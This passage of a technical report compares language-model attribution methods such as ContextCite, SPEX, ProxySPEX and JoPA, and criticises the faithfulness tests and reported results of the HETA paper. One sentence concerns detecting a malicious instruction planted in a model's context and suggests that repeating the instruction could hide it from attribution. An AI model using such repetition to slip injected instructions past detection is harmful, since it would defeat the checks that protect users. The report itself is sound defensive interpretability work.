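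Mehrotra and colleagues say that even adapting the method to vision transformers, which divide an image into tokens, is not straightforward. For language models, neither their experiments nor those of Zhang and Wang show how often local cross-terms agree with joint removals. This would be easy to test on short prompts. A prompt of 40 tokens has only 780 pairs, so one could remove each pair in turn and compare the true interactions with the estimates in sign and rank.

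## Removing groups of tokens and finding the interactions that matter

Measuring every pair takes one joint removal per pair, and it still misses a fact that the prompt states three times. We can instead remove large random groups of sentences. If each sentence has a 50% chance of removal, a quarter of the random versions of Mira's prompt lack both Oslo sentences, and these versions show the change that no single removal shows. Each run also tests many sentences at once, so a few dozen runs can provide information about a hundred sentences. It is harder to work out from the mixed results which sentences were responsible.

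### A linear surrogate

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, solve this with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the language model's outputs under many removals. The method has four steps:

1. Let the model write its answer from the full context.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, giving each an even chance of staying.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability $p$ of the original answer as log-odds, $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds suit a sum of weights because they have no upper or lower limit.
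4. After 32 or more such runs, choose a constant $b$ and one weight $w_i$ per sentence to minimize

$$\sum_{k}\Big(y_k - b - \sum_i w_i x_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $x_{ki}$ is 1 if run $k$ kept sentence $i$ and 0 if not. The weights are the attribution scores.

The last term is the LASSO penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. One of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, has 98 weights, too many to determine from 32 runs without the penalty. Two sentences mattered in that example, and their effects were additive, so the linear surrogate fitted well.

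The penalty is reasonable if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues support this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changes the answer's probability by at least a factor of two, and the count is usually small. But they remove sentences one at a time, so they miss redundant ones.

In Mira's case, the best linear surrogate gives each Oslo sentence a weight of 2.197 (calculated for this report using all subsets and no penalty). These weights are better than the zeros from single removals, but the surrogate's predictions are wrong for every subset.

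| Oslo sentences kept | True log-odds | Predicted log-odds | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.197 | 3.296 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One | 2.197 | 1.099 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | −2.197 | −1.099 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The two sentences about keys also get weights of 2.197 each. Only the constant $b$ differs, at −1.099 for the redundant Oslo sentences and −3.296 for the keys. The two switch presses get weights of zero. The surrogate's fit does indicate a problem, though, because the surrogate explains only two thirds of the variance for the Oslo sentences and the keys, and none for the switch presses.

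The credit each copy gets also shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With uniform sampling, a sentence's weight is its average effect over all subsets of the other sentences, and a copy has an effect only when every other copy is missing. Each copy gets 2.197 when there are two, 0.275 when there are five, and 0.009 when there are ten. Shapley values would still divide the full effect of 4.394 equally among the copies. With five copies, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random runs removes them all, which would leave the surrogate fitted to data with no evidence that the fact matters.

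ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction planted in the context as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But repeating the instruction might well hide it, as it does with single removals, although it would take more copies.

On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, text similarity and single removals. Compared with single removals, it takes less compute for long contexts and is better at choosing several sentences to remove together.

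### Learning from removals once

A ContextCite surrogate describes one answer, so the next answer needs a new set of runs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduce AT2, which learns from removals once and then reuses what it has learned. Its score for source $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(i),$$

where $A_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens. The weights $\theta_h$ are the same for every prompt. Training adjusts them so that the summed scores of the sources that remain after a random removal correlate with the answer's log-odds.

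Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, while a separate surrogate needs at least 32 passes per answer. Training therefore saves computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted to many removals, even when its training examples came from a general instruction dataset instead of the task being tested. On questions that need facts from two passages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2's scores to discard the less important passages. This improved the answers more than selecting passages with a surrogate fitted to 32 removals.

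AT2 may handle repeated facts better than ContextCite. If a head divides a fixed amount of attention equally among the copies, each gets an equal share of the score, as with Shapley values. But AT2 predicts a joint effect by adding scores, so it can't distinguish two copies from two keys. It also removes nothing from the new prompt, so it can't check its prediction there.

### Surrogates with interaction terms

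A surrogate can predict joint effects if it has terms for groups of tokens. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Linear methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, although masking "never" makes the review negative.

SPEX treats the model's output as a set function, $f(S)$, where $S$ is the set of tokens kept. The output can be a logit, the log-probability of an answer or, in principle, minus a KL divergence. Any such function is a sum over all possible groups $T$:

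$$f(S) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}.$$

This is the Fourier transform for sets. Each group $T$ contributes $+F(T)$ to the coefficient of $S$ if $S$ and $T$ share an even number of tokens, and $-F(T)$ if they share an odd number. A single token's coefficient is minus half its weight in the uniform linear surrogate. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its second difference, averaged over every combination of the other tokens.

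The coefficients for the three earlier examples, on the log-odds scale, show what the extra term adds (worked here).

| Case | Constant | Each sentence | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (ticket, hotel) | 1.099 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| Conjunction (two keys) | −1.099 | −1.099 | +1.099 |
| Parity (two presses) | 0 | 0 | +2.197 |

The pair's coefficient has the opposite sign from the interaction defined in this report, so a negative coefficient means redundancy. With this term, the surrogate exactly reproduces the values for all four subsets in every case.

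A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large (sparsity) and that these few involve small groups of tokens. Even so, 1,000 tokens contain more than 8 trillion groups of five, so the method must find the important groups without listing all the candidates.

### How SPEX finds the groups

SPEX chooses its removals so that the results work like a coded message:

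1. It picks 256 patterns of removal with a regular structure and runs the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many groups. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the runs after flipping certain tokens in every pattern, removing them where they were present and restoring them where they were absent. This reverses the sign of a group's coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the flipped tokens. Flipping each token in turn would therefore reveal a group's members one by one.
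3. To save runs, it flips sets of tokens taken from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication. For 1,000 tokens this takes 55 repeats instead of 1,000. The decoder can tolerate some wrong signs, as long as the number of errors plus the size of the group is at most five.
4. It does all this for three independent collections of patterns. After identifying a coefficient in one collection, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals in the others, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its total.

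The whole procedure takes $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ runs for 1,000 tokens and 31,488 for 100. A version with 16 patterns per collection takes 1,968 runs for 100 tokens but can separate fewer coefficients.

Kang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well each surrogate predicts the output for random subsets. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. LIME is an established linear surrogate that gives more weight to subsets close to the full prompt, and SHAP is a standard estimator of Shapley values. The pairwise surrogate has a term for every pair.

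| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | Every pair | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | too costly | −1.17 |
| Movie reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly | −17.31 |
| Reading comprehension, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | too costly | −5.29 |
| Two-step questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −1.09 |
| Two-step questions, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
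| Two-step questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly | −0.31 |

The gain over a linear surrogate is largest for short contexts in which the answer depends on combining sentences. It can be small for long texts, and at 32–63 sentences a surrogate with a term for every pair did slightly better than SPEX. SHAP's poor results are partly due to the test, since sums of Shapley values don't necessarily predict the output when half the prompt is missing.

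For a more direct check, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and pulling the lever does nothing except possibly strain someone who hasn't stretched. A three-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the sentence about stretching and to a three-way interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason for the correct answer. This is one prompt, but the deletion tests the explanation on the model's actual answers.

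### Fewer runs with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most uses of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

ProxySPEX removes random sets of tokens, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees, each trained on the errors that remain after the previous ones. Mira's case needs only one tree, which predicts 2.197 if the ticket sentence is present. Otherwise, it checks for the hotel sentence and predicts 2.197 if that is present and −2.197 if it isn't.

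The Fourier coefficients can be computed directly from the trees. At each split, the average of the two branches contributes to the coefficients of groups without that token, and half the difference contributes to those of groups with it. For Mira's tree, this gives exactly the coefficients in the table above. ProxySPEX then keeps the largest coefficients and can refit their values to the recorded outputs. In the tests, about 200 coefficients were enough.

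Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or 1,329 to 5,315 for 100 sentences. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Its surrogates were also about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear ones across four datasets, and the advantage grew with the number of runs. The reduction in runs relative to SPEX is smaller for long inputs. At 512 words, $8n\log_2 n$ is 36,864 runs, close to the 39,168 that SPEX uses.

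An interaction surrogate can also be used to choose which tokens to remove together. Under a linear surrogate, the best choice is the tokens with the largest weights, but with interactions, the effect of removing one token depends on which others are removed. Butler and colleagues therefore solve an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no choices, in which a group's term counts only if all its members remain. Removing the tokens chosen this way changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen with a linear surrogate.

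The evidence that interactions are hierarchical covers fewer kinds of model than the method is meant for. For each of the largest coefficients, Butler and colleagues dropped one token from the group at a time and checked whether the coefficients of the smaller groups were also among the largest. More than 80% were. But they measured this on a small sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, neither of which generates text.

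### When a few terms are not enough

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the sparsity assumption doesn't hold. Repetition can break this assumption. With three Oslo sentences, all seven possible groups have the same coefficient, −0.549. With ten, all 1,023 groups have a coefficient of −0.004, and these coefficients are too small and too numerous to recover from noisy outputs.

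A surrogate can fail this way and still have a high $R^2$. A random subset leaves out all ten copies of the fact only once in 1,024 draws on average, so a surrogate that ignores them scores almost as well on the test. Its prediction would still be wrong by 4.394 in log-odds when all ten copies are removed.

Parity is sparse, but it isn't hierarchical. Neither switch press has an average effect, so splitting a decision tree on either one brings no immediate improvement that would lead to the second split. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in boosted trees, which performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five and no smaller groups. SPEX can find parity from the pair's coefficient alone, without the smaller groups.

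SPEX may also be limited by input length. On movie reviews, the average number of coefficients it recovers falls from 370 to 82 as the length rises from 8–15 words to more than 1,000, and its $R^2$ falls from 1.00 to 0.71. Longer reviews may depend on fewer interactions, but it seems at least as likely that SPEX misses more of them.

Random removal also changes what the scores measure, because a typical sample has lost half its tokens and the coefficients are averages over these badly damaged prompts. This helps with the three Oslo sentences, whose pairwise interactions are zero in the full prompt. For ordinary text, however, an effect measured with half the words masked may have little to do with how the model processes the intact prompt.

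### Searching for one influential set

Sometimes the goal is only to find the few tokens whose joint removal would change the answer most. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, search for this set directly, with a method later renamed JoPA (joint prompt attribution). For a chosen number of tokens $k$, it looks for the set $R$ that maximizes

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full prompt}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt without } R).$$

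Their example is "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little because the model can infer one from the other. They say removing one word at a time would rank "his" as the most important word.

JoPA computes the gradient once and starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps one token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients. JoPA keeps a swap if it lowers the probability of the original answer and undoes it otherwise. Testing each swap takes one run of the model.

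The search can get stuck on the redundancy it is meant to find. Suppose the starting set contains neither Oslo sentence. Swapping one into the set has no effect while the other remains in the prompt, so JoPA undoes the swap and never tries the pair. The gradients don't help either, since they can be close to zero for repeated information. In a real model, removing one copy usually has some small effect, which may be enough to guide the search. Trying some swaps of two tokens at once would be safer.

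JoPA returns a set of tokens, but doesn't show whether they are redundant, conjunctive or individually important. Removing every subset would distinguish these cases, but would take $2^k$ runs for a set of $k$ tokens.

### Exact single scores can choose the wrong set

Choosing the $k$ tokens with the highest single scores fails in Mira's case because both scores are zero. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) shows that this method can also fail badly when every score is positive and exact.

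The setting is a method that speeds up the processing of long prompts by limiting an attention head to $K$ earlier positions. The method removes all the other positions together, and the softmax then rescales the remaining weights. In the main example, a head has four positions, and the next token depends only on the head's output, which is 2.15 when all four are present.

| Position | Attention weight | Value | Output if removed alone | KL score |
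|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.688 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 2.611 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.438 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.600 | 0.0137 |

If we use the single-token scores to choose which two positions to keep, we keep 1 and 4. That gives an output of 3.071 and a KL divergence of 0.0172. Keeping 3 and 4 instead gives an output of 2.214 and a divergence of 0.00013, which is 133 times smaller.

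This happens because the effects of removing tokens can add up or cancel, as described earlier for small KL changes. Removing position 2 or 3 alone raises the output, so removing both raises it much further. Removing position 1 lowers the output and removing position 2 raises it, so removing both leaves it almost unchanged. The single-token KL scores measure the size of each change but not its direction. Mirzanejad also proves that adjusting the values can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

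Signed scores would not solve the problem in general, because which of two positions is better can depend on what else the head keeps. Suppose the full output is 0, all weights are equal, and the head may keep two positions. If it already keeps a value of −2, adding +1 gives an average of −0.5, while adding −1 gives −1.5, so +1 is better because its average is closer to 0. If it already keeps +2 instead, −1 is better. No fixed ranking of +1 and −1 is right in both cases. Mirzanejad extends the proof to every $K$ of two or more.

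Mirzanejad tested how often this matters using two attention heads in each of three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with 30 prompts per model. For each head and prompt, he took the 24 positions with the most attention and evaluated all 10,626 ways to keep four of them. In 164 of the 180 cases, the best set had a KL divergence at least 10% lower than that of the set chosen by exact single-token scores.

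The absolute differences were small, with medians between 0.0002 and 0.0025 nats, and the set chosen by single scores changed the model's most likely next token in only 4 of the 180 cases. Each change was to one head, so other heads could still carry the information. The experiment shows that single scores are often a poor way to choose a set, but not that the choice often changes what the model writes.

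Trying every swap of one kept position for one discarded position takes only 80 evaluations, and it found an improvement of at least 10% in 157 of the 164 cases. Swaps like JoPA's can therefore work well when each one has a measurable effect.

### Interactions between scores and inside the model

A token's attribution score may change when another token is missing, so attribution scores can reveal interactions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) turns this into a general method for any attribution technique. The method keeps token $i$ in the prompt and computes the Shapley value of every other token's effect on $i$'s score. These values, plus the score $i$ would get alone, add up to $i$'s original score.

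Mira's ticket and one of the keys have the same Shapley value, 0.879, but splitting that value distinguishes them. For the ticket, it splits into 1.758 for the sentence alone and −0.879 for the influence of the hotel booking (calculated here). For the key, it splits into 0 for the key alone and +0.879 for influence.

With gradient-based scores, one token's influence on another can differ from the reverse influence, and this asymmetry reflects the attribution method as well as the model. For the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the Shapley version gives equal influences in both directions, while the version based on gradient times input makes one twice the other. The method also has to recompute the attribution for many reduced prompts, so it isn't a low-compute substitute for joint removal.

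Another approach removes an interaction from the model's internal state instead of removing tokens. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses prompts with three varying parts, $A$, $B$ and $C$. It splits the activation at the last token into an average, a contribution from each part, and terms for their interactions, then subtracts one interaction term and lets the model continue.

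Subtracting the term for $A$ and $B$ at layer 15, or the three-way term at layer 18, drastically changed performance. Subtracting either of the other two pair terms hardly affected how often the correct answer was among the top three predictions. This is evidence that later layers use particular interactions, which removing tokens from the prompt can't establish. The evidence comes from one family of artificial tasks, and the method requires many prompts of the same form.

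### Cost, unit size and what each method can express

The table compares the methods for a context of 100 units, such as sentences. A run for a long answer takes more computation than a run for a single token.

| Method | Units in the tests | Model runs | Joint effects it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | tokens, sentences, passages | 101 | none |
| ContextCite | mainly sentences | 32–256 | only sums of separate effects, but redundant units get some credit |
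| AT2 | tokens, sentences | less than half, after about 64,000 for training | only sums of separate effects |
| Every pair | any | 5,051 | exact pair interactions in the full prompt |
| SPEX | words, sentences | 1,968–31,488 | groups of up to about five, if few matter |
| ProxySPEX | words, sentences | 1,329–5,315 | groups whose smaller subgroups also matter |
| JoPA | tokens | one gradient, then one per attempted swap | the total effect of one set |

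The sketching method of Liaw and colleagues can reduce the computation needed for the first row, but it estimates the effects of the same single removals. They also point out that surrogates have no guarantees and can fail when parts of the context interact nonlinearly.

For 100 sentences, the largest ProxySPEX budget takes about as much compute as removing every pair. Pairwise removal is better when redundancy involves only two sentences, because its results are exact and concern the prompt the model actually received. ProxySPEX is more useful when a fact appears three or four times, because it can find the larger group. Both methods take a lot of compute for individual tokens in a long prompt, so it makes sense to start with whole passages and divide only those that matter.

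## How faithfulness is tested and what the results show

Researchers support each of these methods with faithfulness tests, which differ in the joint effects they can detect. An attribution score can do perfectly on one test and fail another, even with the same prompt and model.

### Single removals and random subsets

One common test removes each token alone and checks how well the measured effects correlate with the scores. This works well for checking a fast approximation, such as a gradient. But a single-removal score always passes if the test uses the same removal and the same measure of change, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the score. The test also never removes more than one token at a time, so joint effects can't influence the result.

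A more demanding test is to remove random sets of tokens and compare the sum of each set's scores with the measured effect of removing it. The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to evaluate ContextCite, is the rank correlation between these sums and effects. The $R^2$ that Kang and colleagues report for SPEX also depends on the size of the effects.

The two tests can give very different results on Mira's prompt. Suppose the prompt also contains two weak hints, A and B, which add 0.2 and 0.1 to the lead of "Oslo" over "Bergen" whatever else is in the prompt. The ticket and hotel sentences are redundant, as before, so removing both lowers the lead by 4.394, while removing only one leaves it unchanged. The table, calculated for this report, compares two sets of scores over all 16 ways to keep or remove these four sentences.

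| Scores | Ticket | Hotel | Hint A | Hint B | Rank correlation with single removals | Linear datamodeling score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.3% |
| Shapley values | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.78 | 0.81 | 67% |

The single-removal scores pass the first test perfectly but explain almost none of the variation between subsets. The Shapley values fail the first test but do much better on subsets. KL scores would rank the sentences the same way as the single-removal scores, so they would get the same two rank correlations.

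The linear datamodeling score of 0.61 looks respectable even though the attribution scores miss the only large effect in the prompt. It is this high because 12 of the 16 subsets keep at least one Oslo sentence, and the hints' scores put those 12 in the right order. The other four subsets change the lead by more than ten times as much, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. It is therefore best reported together with $R^2$ or the average error.

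As with ContextCite's surrogate, the unexplained third of the variance is due to the interaction, which no set of single-token scores can capture. The subset test can therefore show that an additive explanation is incomplete, but pair scores are needed to tell whether the missing part is redundancy, conjunction or parity.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve removes the highest-scoring tokens first and tracks how fast the probability of the original output falls. An insertion curve starts with every token removed and restores the highest-scoring ones first. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the usual measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the original output's probability after removing the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens remain, so lower is better. The area over the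 perturbation curve (AOPC) averages either measure over several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Deletion can detect redundancy. In the example above, deleting in order of single-removal score removes the two hints first, which lowers the lead by only 0.3. Deleting in order of Shapley value removes both Oslo sentences first, which lowers it by 4.394. But deletion is a weak test for conjunction. Removing one key is enough to keep the safe shut, so a ranking with one key first and the other last has the same deletion curve as a ranking with both keys at the top.

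Insertion has the opposite strengths. The model predicts "open" again only when both keys have been restored, so a ranking that misses one key scores badly. With redundant sentences, restoring one copy fully recovers the prediction, so the score doesn't depend on where the other copy ranks.

Neither curve works well for parity, because the prediction recovers when the second switch press is also removed. Some versions of the test hide this recovery. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so the curve cannot rise.

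These curves normally depend only on how the tokens are ranked by score. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues also report, adds a penalty when the share of the total score removed so far differs from the share of the prediction lost. Even with this penalty, a curve tests only one series of nested token sets, about 20 sets in their experiments, out of all the sets one could remove.

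### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

HETA's largest reported advantage is on two measures that remove tokens only partially. Zhao and Aletras (2023) introduced them in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* because ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the top tokens alike. Soft normalized comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) sets each number in a token's embedding to zero with probability $a_i$, the token's score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Soft normalized sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each number with probability $a_i$ and sets the rest to zero.

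Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted both measures to text generation. They compare whole distributions using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{erased}})}{H(P, P_{\text{zero}})}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P, P_{\text{zero}}) - H(P, P_{\text{kept}})\big)}{H(P, P_{\text{zero}})}.$$

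$P$ is the original prediction, and $P_{\text{zero}}$ is the prediction when every embedding is zero. The other two terms are the predictions after the partial erasures. Zhao and Shan then divide each result by the result for random scores and take the logarithm, so a value of zero means the method does no better than random scores.

Both measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. If every token has a score of 1, Soft-NC erases the whole prompt and Soft-NS keeps all of it. Both ratios then equal 1, although the scores don't show which tokens matter (this report's calculation). A fair comparison therefore requires scaling every method's scores the same way, for example so that they sum to 1.

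Partial erasure also tests redundancy poorly. If two copies of a fact each have a score of 0.5, Soft-NC erases about half the numbers in each embedding. This damages both copies without removing either, so the model may still be able to use the fact.

Zhao and Aletras tested how often each measure scored real attributions above random ones, on the assumption that the real ones are more faithful. Across four text-classification datasets and five attribution methods, Soft-NC did so 52.9% of the time and Soft-NS 46.2%, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for the older measures. These rates somewhat understate how well the measures perform, because ties count as failures and the original formulas produce ties by setting negative drops to zero. Still, a measure that scores the real attribution higher about half the time needs many examples to rank two good methods.

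The results also depend on the settings used. Zhao and Shan's own method, ReAGent, repeatedly replaces random groups of tokens with plausible alternatives and raises the replaced tokens' scores when the target's probability falls. When they varied the share of tokens replaced, the step limit and the number of runs, ReAGent's Soft-NC on one small model ranged from 1.48 to 4.01.

### HETA's reported results

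Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three datasets from the ReAGent study. In LongRA, the model has to produce a word related to one earlier in the prompt, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with a distracting sentence in between. In TellMeWhy, it explains why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio, it continues a biography.

The evaluation compared HETA with nine other methods, including Integrated Gradients, ContextCite, attention rollout and ReAGent. The table lists HETA's Soft-NC score first and the best competing score second.

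| Model | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10.3 / 2.05 | 9.2 / 1.89 | 3.80 / 1.91 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 10.8 / 2.15 | 9.5 / 1.82 | 4.20 / 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 9.9 / 1.55 | 8.6 / 1.28 | 3.70 / 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 10.1 / 2.05 | 9.0 / 1.82 | 3.90 / 1.85 |

HETA also had the highest Soft-NS in every case, such as 2.31 against 0.50 on GPT-J and LongRA.

HETA's advantage nearly disappears in an ordinary deletion test on the same model and dataset. Its deletion AOPC is 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT, an optimal-transport method that isn't in the main comparison. ReAGent scores 0.57 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. Pramanik and colleagues report only that the standard deviation over three runs is below 0.04, so the 0.01 difference doesn't show whether HETA or GiLOT is better. On insertion, HETA scores 0.51 and GiLOT 0.49.

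Deletion depends only on the ranking, while Soft-NC also depends on the size of the scores. HETA could therefore do far better on Soft-NC with only a slightly better ranking, if its scores are larger or more concentrated. The paper doesn't specify how each method's scores were scaled for this test. Its illustrations highlight words with scores of at least 0.5, and one highlights "pizza", "cut" and "knife" together, so the scores in that illustration, at least, don't sum to one.

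The size of the Soft-NC results is also hard to believe. Some results for other methods are negative, which a ratio of distances can't be, so the table must use logarithms, as Zhao and Shan do. If they are natural logarithms, a result of 10.3 means HETA's scores changed the prediction about 30,000 times as much as random scores did. A Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the typical distance for random scores would have to be below 0.00004. On a LongRA prompt of 36 tokens, random scores that sum to one would erase about 3% of all the embedding numbers, which is unlikely to change the prediction so little.

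### Baselines that match other methods

For five baseline methods, HETA's comparison reports results for GPT-J alone that match averages over six models published by Zhao and Shan two years earlier. Those six models were three from the GPT family and three from the OPT family. Four of the five sets of results appear under a different method name in HETA's comparison. All 30 values, covering two measures on three datasets for each method, agree to within rounding.

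| Name in the HETA comparison | Matching method in the ReAGent study | Soft-NC on LongRA, TellMeWhy, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Input × Gradient | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 |
| TDD-backward | Gradient SHAP | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 |
| fAML | Attention rollout | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 |

Similarly, in the Llama results on LongRA, the same five baselines have Soft-NC scores that match Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, a different and much smaller model. Four baselines also have identical Soft-NC scores on all three datasets. Attention rollout, for example, scores −1.48 on each.

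Chance can't plausibly explain this many matches, but a mix-up while assembling the table could. Whatever the cause, these rows can't be used as measurements of the named methods on GPT-J or Llama. This matters for the comparison because Zhao and Shan measured a Soft-NC of 4.885 for Integrated Gradients on GPT-J and LongRA, while the HETA paper gives 1.87. Their ReAGent scores on GPT-J average 3.92 over the three datasets, while the HETA paper's average 1.45.

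### Planted distractors and impossible scores

Pramanik and colleagues also built a test with planted evidence. Each of its 2,000 prompts joins an irrelevant passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the test uses the tokens that both selected. Two experts labelled a sample of 200 prompts by hand. The tokens that both models selected had a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of about 0.88 against the experts' labels.

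The measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), first scales a method's scores so that they sum to one over both passages. It then takes the total for the marked tokens and subtracts the total for the story:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{marked}} a_i - \sum_{j \in \text{story}} a_j.$$

For scores that can't be negative, DSA therefore lies between −1 and 1. HETA's scores are never negative, but its reported DSA values are 4.80 on GPT-J, 5.10 on Llama, 4.25 on Phi-3 and 4.65 on Qwen2.5. ReAGent's are 3.35 to 3.78. The published numbers must come from a different formula or scaling, and without knowing which, one can't tell what a difference of 1.2 between HETA and ReAGent means.

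Even with the right scale, DSA would measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because the labels record which tokens another model marked as necessary. It is reasonable to require a method to avoid the story, since the story is irrelevant to the question. But each prompt has one passage with evidence, and a method gets the same DSA however it divides the score among the marked tokens, so DSA can't distinguish two redundant words from two words that the model needs together.

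### What the ablations show about curvature

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Pramanik and colleagues report these averages for GPT-J.

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and KL, uniform gate | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |
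| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |

Adding curvature to KL, without the gate, raised Soft-NC and Soft-NS but lowered DSA from 2.74 to 1.68. This is odd because 1.68 is lower than the DSA of either part alone. Once scaled, the sum is a weighted average of the two sets of scores, so its DSA on each prompt must lie between theirs. Its average over prompts can fall below both of theirs only if the part with the lower DSA on a given prompt tends to get more weight there.

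Other details in the ablations also conflict:

- **Two versions that should agree.** A uniform gate multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. Yet the rank correlation between attributions for active and passive versions of a sentence is 0.68 without a gate and 0.61 with a uniform one.
- **An unclear starting point.** In a separate test of the weights, which keeps the gate, setting the curvature weight to zero gives exactly the same three results as "KL only" in a companion ablation. If "KL only" does include the gate, then going from it to "curvature and KL, no gate" changes two things at once.
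- **Different averages.** Full HETA's Soft-NC of 9.78 is supposed to be an average over the three datasets, but the main results average 7.77. Leaving out WikiBio would give 9.75.

A cleaner comparison removes only the curvature term and averages over all four models. On the transplant test described earlier, this lowered the success rate from 86% to 77%. Removing the KL term instead lowered it to 73%, and removing the gate lowered it to 70%, so curvature mattered least of the three. The version without curvature still beat the best competing method, ReAGent, which scored 68%.

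Curvature also helped on other tasks in that comparison, raising the score on a deletion test with altered answers from 0.53 to 0.63 and overlap with the marked tokens from 0.72 to 0.81. These results are the best evidence that curvature improves HETA's rankings, but none of the tests separates prompts with strong token interactions from prompts without them.

The comparison also has no baseline that scores interactions between tokens. Every method returns one score per token, although ContextCite and ReAGent remove several tokens at once and so can give redundant tokens some credit. Pramanik and colleagues didn't test SPEX, Faith-Shap, Integrated Hessians or the removal of every pair of tokens.

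Another test compares HETA's ranking of tokens with the effects of direct interventions. It replaces a token's contribution inside the model with one from a different run and measures how much the target's log-probability falls. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.53 without the gate. A ranking based on interventions alone reached 0.62. Its interventions must differ from the test's, because identical ones would have given a correlation of 1. The test replaces one contribution at a time, so it doesn't measure joint effects.

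### An independent test

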